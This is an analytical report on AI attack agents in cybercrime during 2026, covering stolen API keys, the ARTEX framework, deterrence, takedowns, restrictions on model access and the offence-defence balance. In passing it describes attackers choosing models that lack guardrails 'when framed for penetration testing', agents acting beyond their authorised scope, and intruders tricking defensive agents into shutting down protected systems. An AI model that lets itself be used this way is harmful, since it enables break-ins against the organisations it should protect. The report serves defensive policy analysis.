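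Some keys are worth far more than $100. Some thieves ran up $100,000 in charges in a day, which at $3 per million tokens would pay for about 33 billion tokens, nearly as many as the iPhone campaign used in about two weeks. An operator with little money could therefore run a large campaign at someone else's expense.

Thieves also resell this access. Google found underground shops charging $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. Even the lowest price is higher than the $0.02 to $0.04 that the attackers in the iPhone campaign seem to have paid, so buyers probably want more capable or less restricted models than they could get for less.

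Attackers are looking for AI systems to break into. Amazon runs tens of thousands of decoy servers that imitate popular software. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools on these decoys rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts on all other technology rose by 80 per cent. In one case, an apparently autonomous agent found fake cloud credentials and tried them within ten seconds. Because these are attempts on decoys, they measure attackers' interest better than their success.

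The operator's control panel for NadMesh, a network of hijacked computers that searches for exposed AI services, showed a count of 3,811 keys to Amazon cloud accounts. However, The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) points out that several other figures on the panel contradict one another.

Ordinary credentials can lead to further intrusions too. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers using AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX. Some broke into web servers, searched them for passwords and tried these on the victims' internal databases. Others entered Amazon cloud accounts with credentials obtained elsewhere. They may have stolen these credentials themselves in an earlier attack or used ones stolen by other criminals.

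Stolen business records may help criminals deceive people. According to Apostol's *Klue Supply Chain Breach*, an extortion group altered code at Klue, a market intelligence company, in June 2026 and stole the digital tokens that connected Klue to its customers' systems. The stolen data included customers' business contacts and price quotes. Huntress (2026), one of the victims, warned that criminals might use such details to pose as its employees and attack others.

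Investigators have therefore seen stolen access fund or enable further attacks, at least within a single campaign. They know much less about how often one operator's theft leads to another operator's break-in. The interaction test requires the average number of further intrusions. To calculate it, investigators would have to trace stolen credentials through several sales to the people who finally used them.

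### How attackers get in each other's way

Suppose ten operators each break into 100 shops, chosen at random from the same 1,000 weak ones. They carry out 1,000 break-ins but reach only about 650 different shops, because many are hit more than once. If each shop has only one account worth emptying, the total theft is about 35 per cent less than with 1,000 separate victims. Operators whose agents find the same flaws would overlap even more, so a shared model could concentrate attacks on fewer victims.

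The overlap reduces some losses more than others. For instance, several thieves can copy the same customer records. A victim may also have to pay for more investigation to trace two intruders instead of one.

Some attackers try to keep rivals out. The server holding exploit_agent, the system that wrote and launched its own attacks, also had scripts for removing other attackers' web shells, which are small programs left on a web server so that an intruder can return and run commands. Removing one may stop a rival from stealing more, but the victim still has an intruder. It isn't clear how often the attacker ran these scripts.

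Attackers who use the same tool share its weaknesses. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity, and Help Net Security reports that its rapid retries and sudden jumps between attack stages stand out in computer logs. Operators can change their network addresses and other simple identifiers, but the agents' behaviour is harder to disguise. A security company that learns to recognise this behaviour in one attack can look for it at all its customers, though it may have to allow for differences among the more than 130 circulating modified versions of ARTEX.

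The agents stealing API keys also sent requests to some of Amazon's decoys, which imitated services for accessing AI models. The requests contained the agents' working records, including the names of hundreds of targets. Amazon could then warn customers whom the agents might have attacked, without having to find each intrusion separately.

This advantage for defenders may not last. The NCSC has warned that developers may design future frameworks to be stealthy. If a developer released one for free, even operators who knew nothing about avoiding detection would become harder to find.

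## Can catching attackers and restricting their tools still limit the harm?

Arresting an attacker protects their later targets too, since an attacker who is only blocked can try someone else. Police can't arrest thousands of people scattered across the world, so arrests help most if a few attackers cause most of the harm.

Ross Anderson, Richard Clayton and six other researchers made that case in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), which compared the cost of various crimes with the cost of preventing them. In a talk summing up the results, Clayton (2020) put losses from cybercrime in the narrow sense at about 10 cents per person and spending on defence at about $100. Older kinds of fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars. Anderson thought some police forces were wrong to consider the problem too large for them. In a University of Cambridge press release, *How much does cybercrime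 cost?* (2012), he said that "a small number of gangs lie behind many incidents" and that locking them up would do far more good than telling the public to buy antivirus software.

The team repeated the study in 2019. By then, smartphones had replaced many PCs and many services had moved to the cloud, but the overall pattern of cybercrime was much the same, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). The new paper said that many cybercriminals "operate with near-complete impunity", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?*.

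Losses may have been low partly because people spent so much on defence, so the comparison doesn't prove that moving money from defence to policing would reduce harm. But if criminals faced almost no risk of arrest, police had probably not tried hard enough for anyone to conclude that arrests don't work.

### How concentrated the harm is

The best recent data on concentration comes from leak sites, where many ransomware gangs name their victims and threaten to publish stolen files. Check Point counts the victims named each quarter and the share claimed by the ten most active groups.

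| Quarter | Top ten groups' share of victims | Active groups |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 68% | 51 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 71% | — |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 56–57% | 85 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 71% | 71 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58% | 91–93 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49% | 117 |

Ten groups still accounted for about half of the victims in the latest quarter, and two of them, Qilin and The Gentlemen, accounted for one in four. But the smaller groups together named more victims than the top ten for the first time, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The total rose to a record 2,830, from the 2,139 that *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported for the previous quarter. Groups outside the top ten accounted for about three-quarters of the increase.

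That shift may not last. The top ten's share fell by about 15 points during 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), and was back at 71 per cent two quarters later. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) called that recovery a decisive reversal, but the share fell back over the next two quarters.

A gang's name is also a poor guide to how many people are behind it. A gang called N0n, first seen in September 2026, claimed 133 victims in October, only six fewer than The Gentlemen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) cites the security company NCC Group, which calls such newcomers new brands because the people running them may be experienced criminals. Some of the 117 names could belong to the same people, in which case the harm would be more concentrated than it looks.

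Many separate attackers can also work under one large brand. Gangs such as Qilin rely on affiliates, who carry out the break-ins in return for a share of the ransom. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that the founder of The Gentlemen apparently led one of Qilin's top affiliate crews, fell out with Qilin over money and lured former colleagues away by offering them 90 per cent of each ransom. The usual share is 70 to 80 per cent. If police arrested Qilin's managers, its affiliates could likewise move to other gangs.

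Ransom payments were more concentrated than the latest victim counts. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, received reports of 4,194 ransomware incidents between 2022 and 2024, with more than $2.1 billion in payments. The ten highest-earning kinds of ransomware accounted for $1.5 billion of that, according to The Record (2025). Security Affairs' *FinCEN data shows $4.5B in ransomware payments, record spike in 2023* puts the total at 267 kinds, so fewer than 4 per cent of them accounted for about 70 per cent of the money.

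Cryptocurrency theft is an even more extreme case. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. If a break-in at a small firm costs $10,000, 630,000 of them would do as much damage. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) also attributes the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange to the group. Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack* (2026) reports North Korea's denial. It also reports that after the FBI's announcement, President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", but added that investigators might still conclude that it was.

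The pattern holds beyond that one case. The security company CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) attributes 79 of the 656 cryptocurrency incidents in 2025 (12 per cent) to North Korea. Those 79 incidents accounted for about 60 per cent of the losses.

Stopping one group like this would reduce total losses more than stopping thousands of small operators. But police can't arrest people a state protects, and prison sentences abroad are unlikely to deter a government that is believed to fund weapons programmes with the proceeds.

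### How numbers weaken deterrence

Police needn't catch every attacker if the risk of arrest discourages the rest. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh what they could gain against what they might suffer. In its simplest form,

expected punishment = *q* × *F*

where *q* is the chance of conviction and *F* is how much the punishment would cost the offender. Becker's full version also allows for people's attitudes to risk, since a gambler may accept a small chance of prison that a cautious person would not. He noted a common view among people with experience of the courts that offenders respond more to a change in *q* than to a change in *F*.

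Suppose police and courts can convict 200 attackers a year. If there are 2,000 attackers, each faces a 10 per cent risk of conviction, but if there are 20,000, the risk is only 1 per cent. For someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid conviction, the expected punishment falls from $10,000 a year to $1,000. To offset this, judges would have to replace three-year sentences with 30-year ones. Few courts would do that, least of all to teenagers. When Spanish and German police dismantled the KillSec gang in 2026, one of the three people arrested was a suspected operator aged 16.

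Each new attacker slightly lowers the others' risk of being caught, unless police budgets grow as well. That may attract more attackers, lowering the risk further. Attackers can therefore help each other without any contact, as ordinary thieves do when police are overstretched.

Cheap agents also let an operator spread the risk of punishment over more attacks. An expected punishment of $1,000 a year works out to $100 per firm for someone who attacks ten firms by hand, but only $1 per firm for an operator whose agents attack 1,000, provided the chance of being caught stays the same.

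An attacker's chance of being caught probably rises with the number of victims, because more victims mean more complaints and more evidence. If every victim gives police an independent 1 per cent chance of tracing the attacker, an attacker with ten victims has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught, while one with 90 victims has about a 60 per cent chance. Police are therefore much more likely to catch prolific attackers. They will mostly miss attackers with only a few victims each, who could still do a lot of harm together if there were enough of them.

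Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be punished. Someone who has just downloaded a free framework won't know the conviction rate. They may overestimate it after reading about an arrest, or assume that nobody gets caught.

### What arrests and takedowns have achieved

Booters are probably the closest precedent for ARTEX among those where researchers have measured the effects of policing. These websites charge a few tens of dollars a month to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. They have a great many customers, who need no skill.

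*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but an FBI operation in December 2018, which combined many closures with arrests, cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks.

A larger international campaign began in December 2022. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu and colleagues found that its first wave of site closures reduced attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, but for six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. A second wave had little effect on attacks. The sites that returned lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, but the number of attacks still recovered, so many customers presumably went to other booters.

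A 30 per cent cut that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5 per cent of a year's attacks. That may be worth the cost of a police operation, but police would have to repeat such operations constantly to keep attacks down. A framework such as ARTEX should be even harder to suppress, because its users run their own copies and don't depend on a website that police can seize.

Police have done more lasting damage to individual ransomware gangs. In 2024, Operation Cronos disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest. LockBit relaunched in September 2025, but it named fewer victims each quarter in 2026 and dropped out of the top ten. Researchers cited by Help Net Security suggest that its affiliates had found new partners and declined to return. Even so, the number of victims across all gangs reached a record two years after the operation.

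The payment data are more favourable. American ransom payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third, from $1.1 billion in 2023 to about $734 million in 2024, while reported incidents fell by only 2 per cent. The police disruption of LockBit probably contributed, but victims were also becoming less willing to pay. By 2025 only 28 per cent did so, the lowest share the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis had recorded. These figures do not show how much of the fall in payments was due to the police.

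Sources disagree on whether ransomware activity fell in 2025. Nord Security, which sells security products, suggested that action against LockBit and two other gangs had helped to reduce it. Check Point, however, counted an average of 535 victims a month in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 420 in mid-2024.

### The South Korean arrests

In October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of attacking about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. The suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million records and tried to extort money from 38 of the organisations. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police believe the suspects used AI tools against 60 of their targets.

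Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a case that began in June, when one of the victims complained. Police arrested all seven suspects within four months, with help from an AI system that examined evidence and computer logs. They said they had recovered all the stolen records that contained personal information. So police can still catch attackers who use AI, at least when the attackers live in the same country as their victims.

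The ring apparently grew while police were arresting its members. Police caught six of the suspects between July and September, but didn't catch the alleged ringleader until 15 October. The ringleader reportedly began using generative AI heavily in August, which greatly expanded the operation, and the alleged attacks continued into October. Arresting accomplices may do little if the person who remains can run the break-ins with AI.

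The ring still needed people for some of its work. An accomplice allegedly used Telegram to recruit callers, who phoned employees of the victim organisations to press for payment. The suspects demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) in total, but Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*, citing the broadcaster SBS, reports that only one company paid, handing over $226. The alleged ringleader had worked as a penetration tester, so this case is also weak evidence about what complete beginners can do.

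Another Korean case shows how much catching attackers depends on borders. From late September, someone used ARTEX and Claude Code to attack at least nine South Korean banks. By 7 October, CrowdStrike had identified the likely suspect as a 26-year-old in China, according to Goh's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case. The man reportedly denied involvement and said someone had stolen his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*.

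If CrowdStrike is right, investigators needed only a week or two to find a suspect, but South Korean police can't arrest him without China's help. CrowdStrike could also be wrong, because attackers can leave false trails. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Korea University professor Lim Jong-in warned against assuming that China was responsible just because the tool was Chinese, since people anywhere can download it.

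### Withdrawing a tool

The developer of ARTEX closed the project the day after CrowdStrike named it in connection with the bank attacks. In a statement on 8 October, the developer said that because of the tool's misuse there would be no more public versions or maintenance.

By then it was too late to withdraw the software itself, because people had already made thousands of copies, and a copy works without the developer's permission. Shivam reports that four weeks later Check Point had identified 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX console at some point.

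Closing a project can hinder attackers gradually, because an abandoned framework works less well as AI companies change how programs connect to their models and security tools get new versions. In this case, other people were already modifying copies of the framework and a company was selling a professional edition, so the delay for attackers was probably short. Honest testers who had relied on the free original had to choose between the copies and the paid edition.

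Developers could also build limits into their frameworks before releasing them. ARTEX's rules are supposed to restrict its agents to targets the operator is authorised to test. But CERT-EU noted that the framework does not technically enforce these rules, and that whether agents follow them depends on the settings and the AI model. Stricter enforcement would prevent some accidents, but a criminal could still claim authorisation or remove the check from the code.

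### Limiting access to models

The AI model is in some ways a better place to intervene than the framework. An operator copies ARTEX only once but must send a model a request at every step of an attack. A company that runs the model can refuse those requests, close the account or keep records that might help the police.

Attackers banned from one company's models can switch to another's. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity, but the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, relatively low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Well-resourced attackers use such models too. The security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled the volume of their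 attacks since adopting DeepSeek and other open models, though the models may not have caused all of that rise, according to CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026).

Many of these models are open-weight, so in principle nobody can cut off an operator who runs one privately. But renting the necessary computers is expensive, so many low-resourced operators probably pay for access to a model that a company runs. That company could check its customers and close suspicious accounts. But it would have to persuade its competitors to do the same, because any hosting company can offer the same open-weight model and blocked operators could switch to another one.

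Restrictions on the most capable closed models work only until an open-weight model catches up. In late 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, while the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are for general ability, so the gap for hacking may differ. A delay of a few months could still help if a new model can find flaws that older ones miss, because software makers could use the time to fix them.

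The delay matters less for the attacks that most low-resourced operators carry out, because cheap models can already find default passwords and exposed files. Keeping a better model from these operators prevents only the break-ins that their current model can't carry out.

Restrictions also affect honest users, since a penetration tester and a thief may ask a model the same question. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. It depends on how often the restriction affects misuse and legitimate use, and how much difference it makes in those cases. If the product is above one, the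 harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

Suppose 1,000 attackers and 100,000 honest testers use a model. Each attacker does $50,000 of harm and each tester gains $1,000, so the Value Ratio is $50 million of harm divided by $100 million of benefit, or 0.5. A filter that stops 80 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of the testers has a Targetedness Ratio of 80 divided by 5, or 16. The product of the two ratios is 8, which equals the $40 million of harm the filter prevents divided by the $5 million of benefit it blocks.

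Suppose nine out of ten blocked attackers switch to another model and do as much harm as before. The filter then prevents only $4 million of harm, and the product falls to 0.8. Blocked testers may switch too, which would reduce the cost, unless their clients forbid them to send confidential data to an unfamiliar company. A single provider's restriction can therefore fail this test even when it would easily pass if every provider adopted it.

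Anderljung and Hazell think measures taken during or after misuse are usually better targeted than restrictions on capabilities, because more is known about what the user is doing. They favour restrictions when later measures don't work well enough, the harm is large, or a restriction would hardly affect legitimate users. Police can't reach many of the people who use attack agents, which strengthens the case for restrictions, although potential victims can reduce the need for them by hardening their systems.

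Their paper also suggests watching how an account behaves over many requests instead of judging each request separately. This should work particularly well against attack agents. A single question about a weak password could come from a tester or an attacker, but an account whose agents try to break into 1,200 unrelated shops is much more likely to belong to an attacker. A provider could suspend that account while leaving ordinary testers alone.

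### Chokepoints

When attackers are too numerous to arrest, police and companies can look for a service that many attackers need and few businesses provide. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko and colleagues, found that spammers relied on one such service, payment processing. The researchers followed links in spam to the shops it advertised and bought some of the goods to find out who hosted the sites and processed the payments. Many companies supplied website names and hosting, but just three banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods in the study. A spammer can set up a new website name in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank willing to take the business is slow. Pressure on a few banks could therefore hurt many spammers, including ones nobody had identified.

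Tighter controls on payments would raise the cost of turning an attack agent's break-in into money. If that cost rises enough, even a $4 attempt is no longer worth making for any operator who relies on the same payment services.

The response to the Binance theft shows how fast a payment chokepoint can work. Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion, nearly half of the amount stolen, within the first day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The freeze required no arrests. The FBI also published 628 cryptocurrency addresses and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions linked to them.

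The thieves kept the rest, and Ari Redbord of the analysis company TRM Labs expected them to break it up and launder it through smaller exchanges over several months. Ransomware gangs have similar options. About 97 per cent of the ransom payments in FinCEN's data were in Bitcoin, and most gangs laundered them through unregulated exchanges. A $2,000 theft also will not prompt several companies to act within minutes. To affect small operators, exchanges would need to check every customer routinely, and governments would have to deal with the exchanges that refuse.

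Some criminals are chokepoints because other criminals depend on them. FinCEN linked several ransomware gangs to the same access vendors, who break into networks and sell access to them. Arresting one vendor could disrupt all of those gangs, but Anderson and Clayton's team concluded in 2019 that police were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other offenders. AI agents may also make such arrests less useful, because a gang that can break in cheaply by itself has less need to buy access.

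Hosting companies might do more good by keeping records and helping the police identify customers than by closing servers. About 650 of the ARTEX consoles that Censys found were in two blocks of machines, so one or two hosting companies might have been able to shut all of those down. But an operator can usually rent another server the same day, much as spammers could register another website name.

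Model access lies somewhere in between. Few developers make cheap, capable models, but many companies can host an open-weight one. Checking the identity of paying customers would also miss operators who use stolen API keys, so providers would also have to look for sudden changes in how a customer uses a model.

Victims can also limit extortion by refusing to pay, since it then earns nothing. In the Korean case, 37 of the 38 organisations apparently refused. But refusing doesn't undo the theft. When the Berlin state government rejected a demand from the Rhysida gang in 2026, the gang published about 5.8 terabytes of stolen data. The fall in payments hasn't yet deterred criminals either, since the numbers of ransomware groups and victims both reached records that year. If half as many victims pay the same ransoms, the average attack earns half as much, but agents may have cut the cost of attacking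 by far more than half.

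## Do attackers or defenders gain more when both use agents?

Defenders can use agents too. A software company can have them search its code for flaws before releasing it, and any firm can have them check its settings or investigate alerts. If agents improve defence faster than they make attacks cheaper, the number of low-resourced operators could grow a great deal without causing much more harm.

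The offence–defence balance, an idea from the study of war, compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. According to an old military rule of thumb, an invading force has to be about three times as large as the defending one. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in computer security, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found no consensus among scholars.

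### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that the balance between attack and defense can change even if both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. A wall along half of a border does little because invaders can go round it, while a wall along the whole border may stop them. Defenders may therefore be much safer after both sides double their budgets.

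Their model of computer attacks deals with zero-days. Attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't found. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix each one with probability *d*. On average, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × *a* × (1 − *d*)

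If *a* and *d* are both 0.1, attackers find ten of 100 flaws and defenders have already fixed one of those ten, which leaves nine. If both are 0.5, attackers find 50 and can use 25. If both are 0.9, attackers find 90, but defenders have fixed 81 of them, which leaves nine. Better tools for both sides help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later they help defenders, who by then have found nearly all the flaws.

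The cost of reaching a given result follows the same pattern. Suppose attackers want nine usable flaws, and each side's spending is proportional to the number of flaws it finds. Attackers must find ten flaws if defenders have found ten, 18 if defenders have found 50, and 90 if defenders have found 90. They can therefore spend about a third as much as defenders in the middle case, but must spend the same amount in the other two.

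In the model, the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance. If both use the same AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, as bug reporters already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap favours defenders. In the middle case, complete overlap would leave attackers with no usable flaws instead of 25, as long as defenders fixed each flaw before anyone exploited it.

The model also leaves out new flaws. Agents now write a lot of software, and if that tripled the number of flaws to 300, attackers would have 27 usable ones even if both sides found 90 per cent. For reasons like this, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was unclear. They expected it to favour defenders decisively if defenders could ever find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

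Reducing the number of usable flaws from 25 to nine makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one. If each side found 99 per cent of the original 100 flaws, the chance of at least one usable flaw would still be about 63 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it would be about 10 per cent. Defenders may therefore have to find almost every flaw before break-ins become much rarer. But some attacks need several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

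### Organisations that install fixes late

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders find it. In practice, the software's maker must first release a fix, and every organisation that uses the software must install it. If a system never receives fixes, attackers can use every flaw they find in it. The table extends the simplified model to include such systems.

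| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the system has every fix | Usable flaws if it has none | Average if 60 per cent of systems install fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 41 |

If 60 per cent of systems install fixes, the later gain for defenders disappears. If half or fewer installed them, attackers would benefit whenever both sides got equally better at searching.

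A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new, as the operator of exploit_agent did automatically. Attackers can then use flaws found by either side against unpatched systems, so defenders' discoveries make those systems less safe, and the figures in the third column rise to 19, 75 and 99.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most writing on the offence–defence balance overlooks this problem because it assumes that defenders respond to new threats. That assumption broadly holds for what the paper calls leading-edge organisations, such as the largest technology companies, which take the risk of attack seriously and can change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, have too few security staff, and are slow to adopt fixes and tools. A British government survey cited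 in the paper found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

Large companies can be trailing-edge too. In March 2017, the American credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and installed the fix on most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate list of its systems and to automate the installation of fixes, but it had finished neither.

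AI can help software makers write fixes faster, but waiting for fixes isn't what delays most trailing-edge organisations. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says makers fixed about 97 per cent of the flaws it reported before its deadline for publishing them, normally 90 days. Agents that keep track of a company's computers would be more useful, and might have found the application that Equifax forgot. But every company has a different mix of systems, so each would have to pay to set up the agents and keep them running.

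Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations. He argues that if AI with an expert's skill became widely available, every organisation could protect itself about as well as a large company does now. Small ones might even become harder to attack than large ones, because they have fewer systems an attacker could get in through. Murphy and Stone doubt that organisations that already neglect security would make the effort. Many firms install software fixes late even when they are free, which supports this doubt. Lohn's prediction is more likely to come true for tools that firms don't have to set up themselves.

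The same advance in AI could therefore make leading-edge organisations safer and trailing-edge ones less safe. Operators with few resources would probably gain from this, because they can choose among many targets and don't need to break into the best-defended companies.

### How agents help each side

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then considered how AI might affect each. He concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall, and called his assessments preliminary.

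Defenders' main advantage is that they control the systems under attack. They can decide which services people can reach from the internet and what each account may do before an attacker sees the system. They can also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve very large file transfers. This would sometimes annoy employees, but it would remove much of the benefit of an agent's speed.

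Software makers can also test their code before anyone else has it. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite before the affected version came out. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders should build attack agents and use them on their own systems to learn which flaws real attackers are most likely to exploit. It proposes keeping these agents in closed, audited test environments and using what they learn to train other agents that can only defend.

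A firm can easily run a large AI model on its own computers to scan a gigabyte of its software for flaws. An intruder who wants to do the same must either run the model on the victim's computers or copy the software out, and the victim may notice either one. This advantage doesn't extend to open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers for as long as they like.

Agents let attackers work faster and in greater numbers. Attackers may also benefit from the defensive agents that firms install, because an intruder could trick one into shutting down the systems it is meant to protect. Lohn adds that firms may lose the ability to work without AI. For instance, if a factory removes its manual controls, its staff can't take over when an attacker disables the automatic ones.

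### Whether breaking one step is enough

An attacker usually has to get past several defences, so defenders need to stop only one step of the attack. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 33 per cent chance. Reducing the chance at one step to 8 per cent reduces the overall chance to about 3 per cent.

Some flaws let attackers skip most of the steps. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let outsiders read private information directly from web servers. These servers had few other defences because their purpose was to give users their own information. The flaw had a simple fix, but people who owned firewalls and industrial equipment containing the same software had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to update them. Equipment from manufacturers that had gone out of business never got the fix.

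Cheap agents can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 3.3 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 will succeed about 96 per cent of the time. According to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn warned after the Claude espionage campaign that layered defences were breaking down against attackers who can adapt and work on a large scale. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where he works.)

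But attempts against the same firm aren't independent if the firm notices them. Suppose each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success and a 12 per cent chance of alerting the firm, which then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker will get in at most 20 per cent of the time, however many attempts they make. If the chance of alerting the firm falls to 1 per cent, the attacker can get in up to 75 per cent of the time. More attempts therefore help an attacker who is likely to be noticed much less than one who isn't.

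### What the 2026 evidence can tell us

Attack frameworks were still noisy in 2026, and by November Google had written rules for detecting ARTEX. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expected attacks to become stealthier and predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

Current attack agents tend to set off alerts, which help only if someone sees them in time to act. Large companies have staff watching for alerts day and night, but most small firms do not. An agent may finish an attack in less than three hours, so an alert at midnight is of little use to a firm whose only technician arrives at nine. These alerts therefore protect leading-edge organisations more than trailing-edge ones, unless the small firm pays another company to watch its systems or lets a defensive agent respond by itself.

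Tests of AI models on simulated networks need careful reading for the same reason. In tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model tries to carry out a complete attack. If nobody defends the network, a success shows that the model can get from the first break-in to the final goal, but not whether a security team would have stopped it along the way. Such results may be a fairly good guide to attacks on a small firm that ignores its alerts, but a poor guide to attacks on a bank. To learn whether attackers or defenders gain more, testers would have to run the same attack with and without active defenders, and give the defenders agents as well.

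There is better evidence about how fast attackers exploit known flaws. CrowdStrike found that in 88 per cent of cases in the first half of 2026, attackers used working attack code less than 48 hours after someone published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

The figure doesn't measure how long organisations had to install a fix, because a fix may come out well before any public attack code. It also leaves out attackers who write their own code by studying the fix, which agents make easier. Many attackers already reused public code quickly before they had agents, so we would need a comparable figure for earlier years to estimate how much AI has sped them up.

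Defenders can have very little time to install a fix before attacks begin. On 3 December 2025, the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw called React2Shell and released fixes for it. Working attack code appeared the next day, and two groups linked to China began attacking within 24 hours. In the first four days, CrowdStrike investigated more than 800 signs of possible intrusion at over 80 victims. Only a third of British businesses had a policy of installing fixes within two weeks, and a firm that took the full two weeks would have been open to attack for most of that time.

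Google reported that zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 22 in August, a rise too large to explain by chance alone. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of eight a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 30,000 months. But they are not fully independent, because one attacker may use several together or find a group of similar flaws in the same program.

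The simplified model predicts a rise in zero-days when both sides improve from a low level, but it predicts a similar rise if only attackers improve. If *a* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 while *d* stayed at 0.1, the number of usable flaws would triple from nine to 27. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many flaws defenders were finding. The growing number of disclosed flaws suggests that defenders were finding more. But that number includes flaws discovered only because attackers used them, and it doesn't measure how many firms installed the fixes.

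In September 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) judged that AI had so far benefited defenders but that more autonomous systems might shift the advantage towards attackers. Evidence from 2026 is consistent with such a shift, especially against organisations that install fixes late. But the evidence is too incomplete to show that attackers have gained overall, because successful defence leaves few records. For example, nobody counts the break-ins prevented when a company fixes a flaw before releasing its software.

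### How to measure a shift

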